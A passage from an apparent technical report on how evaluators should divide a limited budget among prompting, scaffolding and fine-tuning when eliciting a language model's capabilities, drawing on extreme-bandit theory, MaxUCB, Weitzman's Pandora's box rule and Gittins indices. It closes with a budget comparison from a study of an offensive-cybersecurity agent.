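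The test compares families, so it never ends work on the last one remaining. An evaluator could apply the same bound to that family alone. Under strict diminishing returns and without noise, if one unit adds nothing, no later unit in that family will either. But fine-tuning's second unit also added nothing, and its score later rose by 55 points.

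## When only the best result counts

The elimination test uses only a family's best score so far, but the other scores are informative too. Suppose one family's attempts score 40, 41 and 40, and another's score 5, 41 and 22. Both have a best score of 41, yet the second seems more likely to produce a 60. The max $K$-armed bandit, in which only the highest score counts, models this kind of choice. Here, each of the $K$ arms is a way of generating attempts, and each pull generates and scores one attempt.

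Cicirello and Smith introduced the problem in 2005, and Carpentier and Valko studied it in 2014 under the name "extreme bandits". Both pairs assumed that the scores follow distributions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2016), Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou asked what a method can guarantee without such assumptions.

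### Why the best average can be the wrong choice

*Cascaded Algorithm-Selection and Hyper-Parameter Optimization with Extreme-Region Upper Confidence Bound Bandit* (Hu, Yu and Liao, 2019) simulates seven arms whose scores follow bell curves. The arm with the highest mean averages 89 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages only 84 but has a standard deviation of 7. The table gives the expected highest score from each.

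| Pulls | Mean 89, standard deviation 1 | Mean 84, standard deviation 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| 3 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| 30 | 91.0 | 98.3 |

The steady arm is better for one or two pulls, and the erratic arm from the third pull on. A method that looks for the highest average would choose the steady arm at every budget. Hu and colleagues instead rank arms by roughly the average plus a large multiple of the standard deviation. With a large enough multiple, their method gave nearly all of 1,000 pulls to the erratic arm.

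The choice also depends on the scores obtained so far. If the evaluator already has a score of 92, a pull of the erratic arm has about a one in eight chance of beating it, compared with about one in 740 for the steady arm.

### The best arm depends on the remaining budget

In the standard bandit problem, someone who knew every arm's distribution would pull the arm with the highest mean, whatever the budget. Nishihara and colleagues show that when only the best result counts, the best arm can depend on the budget. In one of their examples, restated here in scores, arm $s$ scores $100(1-s)$ with probability $s$ and 0 otherwise, for every $s$ between 0 and 1, so higher scores are rarer. The best arm with ten pulls scores 79 about 21% of the time, while the best arm with 100 pulls scores 95 about 4.5% of the time.

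Mixing arms can also beat pulling any single arm repeatedly. In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator has two pulls, and only the lower loss counts. Arm 1 always gives a loss of 1/2. Arm 2 gives a loss of 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise.

- Two pulls of arm 1 give a lowest cost of 1/2.
- Two pulls of arm 2 both cost 1 with probability $(3/4)^2$, so the expected lowest cost is 9/16.
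- One pull of each gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 1/2 otherwise, so the expected lowest cost is 3/8.

Once the evaluator has a result of 1/2, a second pull of arm 1 adds nothing, while a pull of arm 2 might raise the best result and can't lower it. Similarly, an evaluator who already has a dependable prompt can reasonably spend the next unit of budget on something that will probably fail.

### No method can guarantee more than an equal split

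Nishihara and colleagues define extreme regret as the ratio $T'/T$, where $T'$ is the number of pulls a method needs for its expected best result to match that of the best single arm after $T$ pulls. They prove that for any method there is some set of $K$ arms for which this ratio reaches about $K$ or more at arbitrarily large $T$.

An equal split's ratio is never worse than $K$, because after $KT$ pulls every arm, including the best one, has had $T$ pulls. Therefore, no method can guarantee a better ratio without assumptions about the scores.

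The proof uses a problem in which earlier results give no clue about which arms produce the rare good ones. Almost every pull returns a cost of 1, the worst value. Each cost $p_i$ in a sequence of much lower costs $p_1 > p_2 > \dots$ is assigned to one randomly chosen arm, which returns it with probability $p_i$.

1. Someone who knows which arm has $p_i$ needs about $\ln(1/p_i)/p_i$ pulls to be nearly sure of finding it.
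2. Until $p_i$ turns up, the results look almost the same whichever arm has it. A method that does not know the arm has, on average over the possible hiding places, a chance of only $p_i/K$ per pull. It therefore needs about $K$ times as many pulls.
3. Each cost is so much rarer than the one before that finding earlier ones does not help, and later ones are too rare to find by accident.
4. Since this holds on average over random hiding places, at least one fixed arrangement defeats the method at infinitely many of the costs.

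With three arms, $p_1$ is 1/24 and $p_2$ is 1/331,776, so even someone who knew the right arm would need about 4.2 million pulls to be nearly sure of finding $p_2$. The theorem doesn't directly cover a budget of 30 units, but the reasoning behind it applies on a small scale. Suppose that one of three families contains a technique that reveals a hidden ability, that each attempt in that family has a 10% chance of finding it, and that failed attempts look alike in all three. An evaluator who knew the right family would have a 96% chance of finding the technique within 30 attempts. An equal split would put only ten attempts into that family, for a 65% chance. It would need 90 attempts in total to reach 96%, and no cleverer way of choosing families would help.

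With three families, the evaluator therefore needs three times the budget in the worst case. That is tolerable if the evaluator has no good reason to favour one family, but with 81 arms the worst case would be 81 times the budget.

### The rule of 59

Random search has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. Suppose an evaluator draws $T$ attempts independently from the same source, for example by having a program write prompts without seeing earlier results. Each attempt has probability $1-q$ of falling outside the best fraction $q$ of everything the source produces. All $T$ attempts fall outside it with probability $(1-q)^T$, so

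$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the best attempt is in the top } q) = 1-(1-q)^T$$

For the top 5% with 95% probability, the evaluator needs $0.95^T \le 0.05$, or

$$T \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

Rounding up gives what Nishihara and colleagues call the rule of 59. The same calculation gives 299 attempts for the top 1% and 29 for the top 10%. With 30 attempts, the chance of reaching the top 5% is 79%.

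The rule bounds only the best attempt's rank among the attempts that this source would generate, not the highest score the source can reach. Suppose one program writes prompts whose scores are spread evenly between 20 and 40, and another writes prompts whose scores are spread evenly between 20 and 80. The top 5% starts at 39 for the first program and at 77 for the second. The rule is correct for both, but an evaluator with only the first program will never score above 40, whether they make 59 attempts or 59,000.

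Within a single source, a high-ranked result can also score far below the best one. If one prompt in 100 scores 90 and the rest score 30, most of the top 5% score 30. After 59 attempts, the evaluator still has a 55% chance of not having found a prompt that scores 90.

The rule also requires independent attempts, so it does not cover an evolutionary search or an engineer who learns from each prompt. It does not account for the effort each attempt takes, and 59 fine-tuning runs could take up the whole evaluation.

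Nishihara and colleagues also note that users can only know a cleverer method does better than random search if they run random search as well, which removes part of the saving from the cleverer method. For elicitation, a small random sample is probably still worth running, because it gives a baseline for judging a complicated search.

### Assumptions about the highest scores

Many methods avoid the impossibility result by assuming heavy tails, which means that very large results are rare but not vanishingly so. *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) analyses one of these methods, Carpentier and Valko's ExtremeHunter, which estimates how heavy each arm's tail is and uses that to estimate how high the arm's best result is likely to be. Such models suit financial losses or insurance claims, which have no fixed upper limit. They suit test scores less well, because a score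 cannot go above 100%.

Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, assume less about the shape of the tails but still require unbounded rewards. They found that comparing two arms by their highest results is unreliable, because a single lucky draw can decide the comparison. They instead split each arm's results into batches, take the highest result in each batch, and compare the medians of these maxima. With the recommended settings, the simpler of their two algorithms needs about $(\ln T)^3$ pulls of each arm before the comparison, where $T$ is the total budget. If the total budget is 30 pulls, each arm alone would need 39.

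Rezaei Balef and colleagues looked at real tuning scores instead. They ran up to seven families of machine-learning algorithms on four collections of tuning problems, usually for 200 trials with 32 repetitions, and found three patterns. Each family's scores have an upper limit. Many scores lie close to that limit, because a well-tuned model's score changes little when its settings change slightly. The score distributions mostly stay stable as tuning continues, though they shift noticeably in one of the collections.

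To describe the crowding near the top, let $b$ be the highest score an arm can produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $L$ and $U$ satisfy

$$L\epsilon \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{score} \ge b-\epsilon) \;\le\; U\epsilon$$

for every distance $\epsilon$ below $b$ within the arm's range. If $L$ is 1, at least 5% of attempts score within 0.05 of the arm's maximum. The best of 59 attempts will then be that close with 95% probability, so $L$ turns the rule of 59 from a statement about rank into one about score. The maximum is still the arm's own, however, and not the model's ceiling.

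In the tuning data, $L$ was mostly above 1 and $U$ mostly below 10. In the arms that Nishihara and colleagues constructed, the best results are so rare that $L$ is practically zero. Rezaei Balef and colleagues conclude that the impossibility theorem does not apply to tuning problems like theirs. The theorem still holds, but they have supplied a realistic assumption of the kind Nishihara and colleagues had said was missing. Assuming only a fixed scoring range would not have been enough, because the losses in the constructed arms also lie between 0 and 1.

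The evidence for the assumption excludes the extreme 1% of scores at either end, which Rezaei Balef and colleagues left out to get stable estimates of $L$ and $U$. A technique that works once in 500 attempts would barely affect those estimates, but it could be what a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find.

### How MaxUCB works

The method that Rezaei Balef and colleagues built on these findings, MaxUCB, pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest index

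$$U_i = \max(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,n_i}) + \left(\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_i}\right)^2$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $i$, $t$ is the number of the coming pull, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favours arms with few pulls. Doubling an arm's pulls cuts the second term, its bonus, to a quarter at a given $t$. In UCB-E, the method described earlier for choosing prompts, the bonus would fall by only 30%. A faster decline makes sense when scores crowd near the top, because the highest of $n$ scores then approaches its limit faster than an average settles down.

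The bonus is in the same units as the score, so the right $\alpha$ depends on the score's scale. Rezaei Balef and colleagues recommend 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. With scores out of 100, the evaluator would need an $\alpha$ of 5 to make the same decisions, because the formula squares $\alpha$.

Their theorem limits how often MaxUCB pulls a weaker arm $i$. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the expected best scores of the best arm and arm $i$ over $T$ pulls, the expected number is at most

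$$\frac{T^{\,1-2L\alpha\sqrt{\Delta_i}}}{1-2L\alpha\sqrt{\Delta_i}} + 2\alpha\sqrt{U_iT}\,\ln T$$

where $L$ belongs to the best arm and $U_i$ to the weaker one. The bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the share of wasted pulls shrinks as the budget increases. With $\alpha$ chosen from the true $L$, the smallest gap and the budget, the regret falls at a rate of about $K\ln T/\sqrt{T}$. The user does not know $L$ or the gap beforehand.

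The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful at the scale of an elicitation project. For one rival with a gap of 0.11, $L$ and $U_i$ both equal to 1, $\alpha$ of 0.5 and 30 pulls, it allows about 33 wasted pulls, which is more than the whole budget. In the experiments, MaxUCB wasted far fewer pulls than its bound allowed, so the case for using it is mainly empirical.

### Benchmark results

Rezaei Balef and colleagues compared MaxUCB with combined search, in which a single program searches over all algorithm families and their settings at once. When the combined search used random search, MaxUCB did better on 186 of 200 datasets and worse on 10. When it used SMAC, a Bayesian optimiser, MaxUCB did better on 24 of 30 datasets in a second collection and 64 of 103 in a third. Ordinary UCB, which is designed to maximise the average result, beat SMAC on only 9 of the 30.

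The setting of $\alpha$ mattered a good deal. The table shows on how many of the 30 datasets MaxUCB beat SMAC.

| $\alpha$ | After 50 trials | After 100 trials | After 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 21 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 9 | 22 |

When $\alpha$ is 0, the method always returns to the arm with the best score so far and loses its early lead. With a high $\alpha$, it uses more of the budget on exploration and takes longer to make up for it.

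MaxUCB did less well where the best family changed during tuning. On the collection of 103 datasets, Rising Bandits, the elimination test for rising curves, ended with a lower average loss than MaxUCB. Rezaei Balef and colleagues also tried a burn-in, which gives every arm several pulls before the method starts recording scores. The burn-in improved the final result on the few datasets with large shifts, but worsened early results on all of them.

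### MaxUCB on the running example

The running example does not meet MaxUCB's assumptions, because each family's score depends on the work already done, but it still shows how the index handles a slow starter. With scores divided by 100 and a budget of 30 units, the result depends entirely on $\alpha$.

| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Units for prompting | 5 | 7 |
| Units for scaffolding | 22 | 9 |
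| Units for fine-tuning | 3 | 14 |
| Best score after 15 units | 54 | 50 |
| Best score after 30 units | 54 | 65 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, fine-tuning scores 10 on each of its first two units. Its bonus then grows until its index reaches $0.10+0.48=0.58$, just above scaffolding's 0.56, and it gets the sixteenth unit. The new score is only 11, and the extra pull cuts the bonus to about 0.22. Fine-tuning never gets another unit, and most of the budget goes to scaffolding, which keeps receiving units long after it has levelled off.

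With $\alpha$ at 1, the larger bonus gives fine-tuning a fifth unit on pull 20, and its score rises from 12 to 30. Fine-tuning narrowly gets the next unit too, with an index of 0.671 to prompting's 0.667. Its score then rises to 48, which puts it well ahead, and reaches 65 on pull 25.

With a budget of 15 units, the smaller value would have scored 54, compared with 50 for a setting of 1, so 1 is not the better setting in general. This matches the benchmark finding that more exploration takes longer to improve results.

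A burn-in works well here. If every family gets four units before MaxUCB starts recording scores, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 also reaches 65 on pull 25. A burn-in applies the waiting period to prompting and scaffolding too, unlike completing only the fine-tuning set-up first.

### When the arms are different kinds of work

The families in these benchmarks all improve by searching over settings. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines*, built a benchmark closer to the evaluator's problem. Its five arms are fine-tuning one pretrained model, fine-tuning another, running a complete automated machine-learning system, tuning a neural network, and combining the predictions of several models. All five make predictions from tables of data, and each run lasts two hours.

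The score distributions of such arms differ in shape, some arms' scores gradually rise as work continues, and a pull takes longer on some arms than on others. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger therefore trained a small neural network on artificial score sequences to predict the distribution of an arm's future best score from its results so far. Their method, PS-PFN, draws one value from each arm's predicted distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

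After a third of the time, PS-PFN was ahead of MaxUCB on 18 of the 30 datasets and behind on 8. At the end it was ahead on 16 and behind on 10, a difference that chance could explain. MaxUCB also had a slightly lower average loss at the end, so it performed reasonably well outside the conditions it was designed for. PS-PFN finished ahead of Rising Bandits on 24 datasets and behind on 6.

A second version of PS-PFN allows for pulls that take different amounts of time, and an evaluator could copy its method. It divides the remaining time by an arm's estimated time per pull, then predicts the best score the arm would reach with that many pulls. With ten days left, an evaluator would compare the likely best score from 100 more prompts, at ten a day, with the likely best from five more fine-tuning runs, at two days each. Dividing each technique's average score by its time per attempt would not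 show which is the better choice, because a quick attempt that fails to beat the current best adds nothing. In the experiment, allowing for time gave PS-PFN 17% more pulls in the same total time but did not reliably improve the result.

### Whether elicitation scores have the right shape

Nobody appears to have published the distribution of a language model's scores across a large random sample of prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning runs. Success rates have an upper limit, and whether they cluster near it probably depends on why the model fails.

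If a model already understands a task and prompts differ mainly in wording, most reasonable prompts should score close to the best one. The 205 mathematics prompts that Zhou and colleagues found hard to separate are consistent with this. MaxUCB should work well here, but the evaluator has less to gain from it because nearly any prompt would do.

If success depends instead on one uncommon ingredient, such as the right answer format or a particular tool, most attempts score low and a few score very high. The logic task on which better prompts sharply raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy may have been like this. When Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger simulated arms with rare high scores, even a version of PS-PFN trained on exactly that kind of distribution did poorly. They suggest that such problems need more exploration than the budget allowed. Rezaei Balef and colleagues also report that MaxUCB gets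 worse as scores depart from its assumptions.

Score distributions are plausibly stable when a program writes each prompt independently, or when fine-tuning runs use a working pipeline, but not when an engineer improves one scaffold day after day. MaxUCB also keeps an arm's highest score permanently, even if that score was lucky, so the evaluator should retest high scores before entering them in the index.

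An evaluator can partly check the shape by sampling about 60 prompts at random and counting how many score within 5 points of the best. If $L$ is at least 1, the expected number within 5 points of the family's true maximum is at least three. A single prompt far above the rest is a reason to distrust MaxUCB and explore more widely. A cluster near the top favours MaxUCB, but it is weaker evidence because the evaluator can measure distances only from the best prompt seen so far. If a prompt scores 40 points higher but turns up once in 1,000 draws, 94% of such samples would miss it.

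## Stopping when another trial is not worth its cost

MaxUCB and the other methods for finding one high score run until the budget is gone. An evaluator who already has a score of 54 may instead want to know whether one more fine-tuning run is worth doing. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a problem of this kind. Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible reward is. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best reward. In elicitation, a box is an untried technique, its reward is the score it achieves, and its cost is the staff time and compute needed to try it, converted into points of score.

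Each box has a reservation value $z$, the solution to

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X-z,\,0)] = c$$

where $X$ is the unknown score and $c$ is the cost. An evaluator whose best score so far is exactly $z$ would gain as much on average from the trial as it costs. Weitzman's rule is to try techniques in order of $z$, highest first, and to stop once the best score so far is at least as high as every remaining $z$.

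Suppose a fine-tuning run costs the equivalent of 2 points, and scores 65 with probability 0.2 and 30 otherwise. Then $0.2(65-z)=2$, so $z=55$. An evaluator whose best score so far is 54 should do the run, because its expected gain of $0.2\times 11=2.2$ points is slightly more than its cost. If the probability of success is only 0.1, $z$ falls to 45 and the evaluator should stop. The failed run's score of 30 doesn't affect either decision, because the evaluator would keep the 54.

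### Why the riskier option can come first

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which it is wrong to start with the box that has the higher average gain on its own. A searcher already has a reward of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. After the cost, opening only box 1 gains 1 on average, and opening only box 2 gains 0.6. But box 2 has the higher reservation value, 13 compared with 12 for box 1, so under the rule the searcher opens box 2 first.

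Either way, the searcher opens the other box only if the first is empty. Starting with box 2 costs an extra 0.3 on average because the searcher opens a second box more often. But when both boxes are full, the searcher gets 18 instead of 14, which is worth 0.4 on average. The expected result is 11.4, compared with 11.3 when starting with box 1. Weitzman concludes that options with a small chance of a very good outcome should be investigated early.

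A proof by Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl shows why no strategy can beat the rule. *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (Banihashem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of argument.

1. Imagine that an outsider pays for every trial. In return, if the evaluator keeps a trial's score, the outsider gets the part of it above that trial's $z$.
2. By the definition of $z$, this part is worth $c$ on average. The outsider breaks even if the evaluator keeps every score that exceeds its $z$, and loses otherwise.
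3. The evaluator is left with at most $\min(X,z)$ from any trial. No strategy can therefore earn more on average than the expected maximum of these capped scores and the score already in hand.
4. Weitzman's rule earns exactly that much. Because it goes in order of $z$, a score above its own $z$ is also above every remaining one, so the evaluator stops and keeps it.

### What the rule assumes

The proof assumes that the result of one trial gives no information about the others. Elicitation often violates this assumption. If a new scaffold helps the model complete the hardest step of a task, fine-tuning probably has a better chance of working too. A trial can then be worth running for the information it gives about other trials, even if its own expected gain is less than its cost. Weitzman expected the best strategy to become very complicated in such cases.

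The rule also requires the evaluator to know the probabilities and the costs, although an average is enough for a cost that varies independently of everything else. The evaluator must also have time to try everything worth trying. If there is time for only one of Scully and Terenin's boxes, box 1 is the better choice. Like the earlier methods, the rule covers only the techniques on the list.

### Cheap prompts and expensive fine-tuning

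Costs and scores are in the same unit, so an evaluator can use the rule to compare a prompt that takes minutes with a training run that takes days. The next table gives three invented options for an evaluator whose best score so far is 54. A failed attempt at any of them scores less than 50.

| | Cost in points | Score if it works | Chance | Expected gain | Gain per point of cost | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
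| New prompt | 0.05 | 56 | 10% | 0.2 | 4 | 55.5 |
| Scaffold change | 0.5 | 60 | 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 57.5 |
| Fine-tuning run | 2 | 65 | 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 55 |

Under this rule, the evaluator tries the scaffold first and stops if the score reaches 60. Otherwise, the evaluator tries the prompt, and moves on to fine-tuning only if the prompt also fails to reach 60.

Ranking by expected gain would put fine-tuning first, while ranking by gain per point of cost would put the prompt first. If the team had fifty prompts like this one and used the second ranking, it would keep trying them until one reached 56. The scaffold would still be worth trying after that, so starting with it could have saved the work on prompts. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that ranking by gain per cost can do arbitrarily worse than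 the best strategy, because it puts too much of the budget into low-cost options of little value. The ranking also doesn't account for the overall level of cost. If every cost in the table were ten times as high, the order by gain per cost would stay the same, but all three reservation values would fall below 54 and the evaluator would stop at once.

### When the first trial needs a pipeline

Suppose each fine-tuning run costs 2 points as before, but the team must first build a pipeline that costs 6. Treated as a single trial costing 8 points, fine-tuning has a reservation value of only 29. But the pipeline can be used for further runs. If each run has an independent 20% chance of reaching 65 and the team stops at the first success, the reservation value with up to $n$ runs solves

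$$(55-z)(1-0.8^n)=6$$

for two or more runs. This gives 46 for five runs, 48 for ten and at most 49 for any number. An evaluator at 40 should therefore build the pipeline if there is time for five runs, but not for one. An evaluator at 54 should not build it at all. Once it exists, though, the 6 points are already spent and the next run has a reservation value of 55 again. A team that still has a working pipeline from an earlier model should therefore keep fine-tuning at scores where a team without one should stop.

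These calculations use the Gittins index, which extends the reservation value to options that reveal their quality in stages. An option's index is the lowest guaranteed score that would be at least as good as continuing to work on that option, when the evaluator can stop at any later stage. Scully and Terenin prove that always working on the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent and working on one doesn't change the others.

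A method that improves slowly at first is more attractive if the evaluator can stop partway. In the running example, fine-tuning scores 12 after four units, jumps to 30 with the fifth and reaches 65 with the tenth. Suppose each unit costs half a point, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of this curve and an 80% chance that the score stays at 12. If the evaluator had to commit to all ten units, the index would be 40. If they can stop when the fifth unit brings no jump, the index is 50. An evaluator whose best score so far is 45 should therefore start fine-tuning only if they can stop early. An evaluator who considered only the next unit would never start.

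Families can also share preparation, such as a test environment that both scaffolding and fine-tuning need. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) represents such preparation as a box that Pandora must open before she can open others. In *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (2023), the total cost depends on which boxes she opens, and the paper shows that this can reproduce any order constraints that form a tree. Shared preparation links the families, so the evaluator can't just compute an index for each one and follow the highest. With only a few options, a computer can still find the best plan by working through every combination of opened boxes and best score so far.

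### Gittins indices for evaluating language models

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies the index to choosing among language models, prompts and sampling settings. Each combination is an arm, and a pull runs it on a small batch of benchmark questions. The method starts with a prior probability distribution for each arm's accuracy and updates it after every batch. The index is high for arms that look accurate, are still uncertain or cost little to test. The search stops when the arm with the highest index has already answered every question.

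The cost of a pull is the money, time or tokens it uses, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ that converts that amount into accuracy. In the experiments with unequal costs, input prices for one benchmark ranged from $0.03 to $5 per million tokens. Xie and colleagues prove that the method is optimal if arms are independent, scores follow bell curves with a known amount of noise, and the evaluator may choose only an arm that has answered every question.

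The experiments replayed stored results from three benchmarks. GSM8K (school mathematics) had 122 arms and PIQA (physical common sense) had 103, with 1,000 questions each. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, had 1,500 arms per subject (15 models with 100 prompts each). The Gittins method usually found a good arm with fewer questions or at lower cost than UCB-E and its low-rank version. Those methods received 10% of full testing, but the Gittins method generally stopped before reaching that amount, and on some of the larger tables it stopped after about 1%.

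The result depended partly on the prior. A general prior centred on 50% accuracy did well on easy MMLU subjects, while priors fitted to a subject's difficulty worked better on medium and hard ones. But Xie and colleagues sorted the subjects by difficulty using average accuracy in the complete results, which an evaluator would not have before testing. The models were also old. Every arm was ready to run, so the experiments did not test whether the index can account for the cost of building a new scaffold or fine-tuning pipeline.

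### Gittins indices for tuning

When options are related, a statistical model can update the predictions for untried ones after every result. The 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues does this for Bayesian optimisation, recalculating every reservation value from the latest predictions. The method is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because it ignores what a trial would reveal about other options. It still matched or beat the alternatives on most problems of moderate difficulty, but ordinary expected improvement did better on a robot-pushing problem.

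That paper mostly used fixed budgets. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the stopping rule itself, which ends the search when no untried option has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They measured each method by its shortfall from the best possible result plus the total cost of its trials. They prove that if the model's prior is correct, their method does no worse on this measure, on average, than stopping after the first trial. This is a weak guarantee, but they report that many other combinations of search method and stopping rule fail to meet it in practice.

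They compared seven stopping rules on 35 datasets for tuning neural networks, at three prices for computing time. Depending on the price and the search method, their rule was in the top three on 21 to 28 datasets and first on 7 to 14. If all seven rules were equally good, each would be in the top three on about 15 datasets and first on about five. In a second benchmark, on choosing the size of image classifiers, simpler rules did better than theirs on two of three datasets. One of these simpler rules stops after five trials without a new best.

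Xie and colleagues did not apply any stopping rule during the first 20 trials because the model's early estimates fluctuate too much. An evaluator with 30 units of effort would use two-thirds of the budget before the rule could take effect.

### A probability nobody has measured

In the first example, the evaluator with a score of 54 should do the fine-tuning run if it has more than about an 18% chance of reaching 65. No one has published how often a fine-tuning run beats a good scaffold by 11 points, so the decision depends on the team's guess at that chance.

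A team can rarely settle the question from its own records. If the true chance of success is 20%, five earlier projects would all fail about a third of the time. Distinguishing a 20% chance from a 10% one would take about 70 comparable projects, allowing a 5% risk of error in one direction and 20% in the other. Rare outcomes are even harder to learn about. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) gives an example in which low values are good. The first box costs almost nothing to open and nearly always holds the ideal value. Very occasionally it is useless, and the searcher must open other boxes, which are all expensive. A small sample would probably not include this case, so no method could use it to learn a good order for opening the other boxes. Records of a few fine-tuning projects can miss a rare success in the same way.

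Banihashem and colleagues bound the harm that a wrong prior can do. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each assumed distribution is off by at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of scoring below any given value, the average loss is at most a constant times $n\epsilon$ for $n$ options. In the example, an evaluator who believes the next run has a 10% chance of reaching 65 when the true chance is 20% stops too early and loses 0.2 points on average, while one who believes 20% when the truth is 10% does the run and loses 0.9 points. These losses are small because the decision is close, but they are calculated as if every point were equally important. The evaluator who stops too early still has a 20% chance of reporting 54 for a model that would have reached 65 on the next run.

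Learning during the search helps in some cases. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of belief-updating rules. But the search must start from some belief, and an evaluator whose initial estimate for fine-tuning is low enough will never do the run that could correct it.

### The price of a point

Converting days of work into points of capability requires a judgement about risk. An evaluator who treats the work of one run as worth 2 points is deciding how much undetected capability is acceptable to save that work. A reasonable objection is that this calculation can hide a safety decision in a technical parameter.

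One reply is that setting any budget already involves the same judgement. The 2024 paper supports this by proving that, for independent options and a limit on average spending, Weitzman's rule makes the best use of the budget at some price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, provided ties are broken suitably. A smaller budget corresponds to a higher price. A manager who allows three weeks for elicitation has therefore also set how much time a point is worth, probably without knowing the figure.

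The later paper on stopping gives a formula for a price that keeps average spending within a budget $B$:

$$\lambda=\frac{U}{B-C}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the first trial and $U$ is how far the best possible result is expected to exceed the first one. If the first trial takes 2 of 30 units, the price is about 0.7 points per unit when the evaluator expects the best score to be 20 points higher, and about 0.2 when the evaluator expects it to be 5 points higher. Both results concern average spending, though, and an evaluator with a release date cannot use time saved on one model to exceed the limit on another.

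The reply shows that evaluators can't avoid the judgement, but not that the price per point should be constant. A safety decision often depends on whether a model passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model's best score so far is 54. A rise to 58 changes nothing, while a rise to 65 may change whether the developer can release the model. A run with a 20% chance of reaching 65 is then worth doing if detecting that capability is worth more than five times the cost of the run. If the chance is 10%, detecting it has to be worth more than ten times the cost. For users who care mainly about a threshold, the 2025 paper by Xie and colleagues similarly suggests valuing scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

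The team doing the work also pays for another run, while other people may bear most of the harm from a missed capability. It would be safer for whoever is responsible for the release decision to set the minimum expected gain that justifies another run before the results come in. The team can then report that minimum and its estimated chance of success along with the score. For example, if the minimum was 2 points and the team stopped at 54 because it estimated a 10% chance of reaching 65, readers can see that it would have continued had its estimate been 20%.

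## Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning compared on equal budgets

Several experiments have improved the same model with different methods and recorded the resources each method used. METR's GPT-4 experiment also compared families of methods, but put unequal effort into them. None of these experiments used a bandit rule to divide its budget among the families. Some published enough scores to work out which early results such a rule would have received and whether it would have chosen well.

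### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, compared prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning on the same budget. They put an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in a simple scaffold and asked how much someone could improve this agent with eight hours on an H100 GPU, which cost less than $36. They tested it on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students and used another 54 exercises for development. With up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt, the original agent solved 58% of the test exercises on an average attempt.

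The experiment covered five routes:

- Repeated sampling runs the agent on the same exercise again until an attempt succeeds.
- Longer runs allow more rounds of commands per attempt.
- Prompt refinement has the model revise its prompt for an exercise after each failed attempt.
- Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at the development exercises.
- Workflow refinement has the model rewrite part of the scaffold and keeps the version that does best on the development exercises.

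The table gives the cost of each route. The middle column applies when the agent has only one attempt at each test exercise, and the last column applies when it can restart from the same point.

| Route | One attempt | Repeated attempts within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | impossible | up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Longer runs | levels off at 40 rounds, 2.5 hours | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
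| Prompt refinement | impossible | up to 15 attempts, each with a revised prompt |
| Self-training | 7.1 hours | up to 3 attempts after training |
| Workflow refinement | 2.1 hours per new version, plus 1.3 for the final test | up to 3 attempts with the new version |

When the agent could retry, prompt refinement scored highest, and repeated sampling and longer runs also gained a lot. The improvement over the original 58% was more than 40% in relative terms, so the score exceeded 81%. Wei and colleagues report the scores of the individual routes only in plots.

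Much of this gain comes from counting an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the 58% is for a single attempt. Each refined prompt is also specific to one exercise and draws on earlier failures at it. The result therefore shows what a persistent user could achieve on those exercises, not how well one improved prompt would work on new ones. Wei and colleagues used the test exercises to pick the best point of each route, and each exercise is worth nearly three percentage points, so some of the differences may be luck.

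### What an early comparison would have seen

If a bandit rule had begun by giving each route one of the eight hours, repeated sampling would have made about four attempts per exercise and prompt refinement about two, assuming an even rate. Workflow refinement would have been halfway through its first new version. Self-training needs 1.7 hours to collect successful attempts and 4.3 to train on them, so it would have had nothing to score for another five hours. Any rule that compared the routes at this stage would have dropped workflow refinement and self-training.

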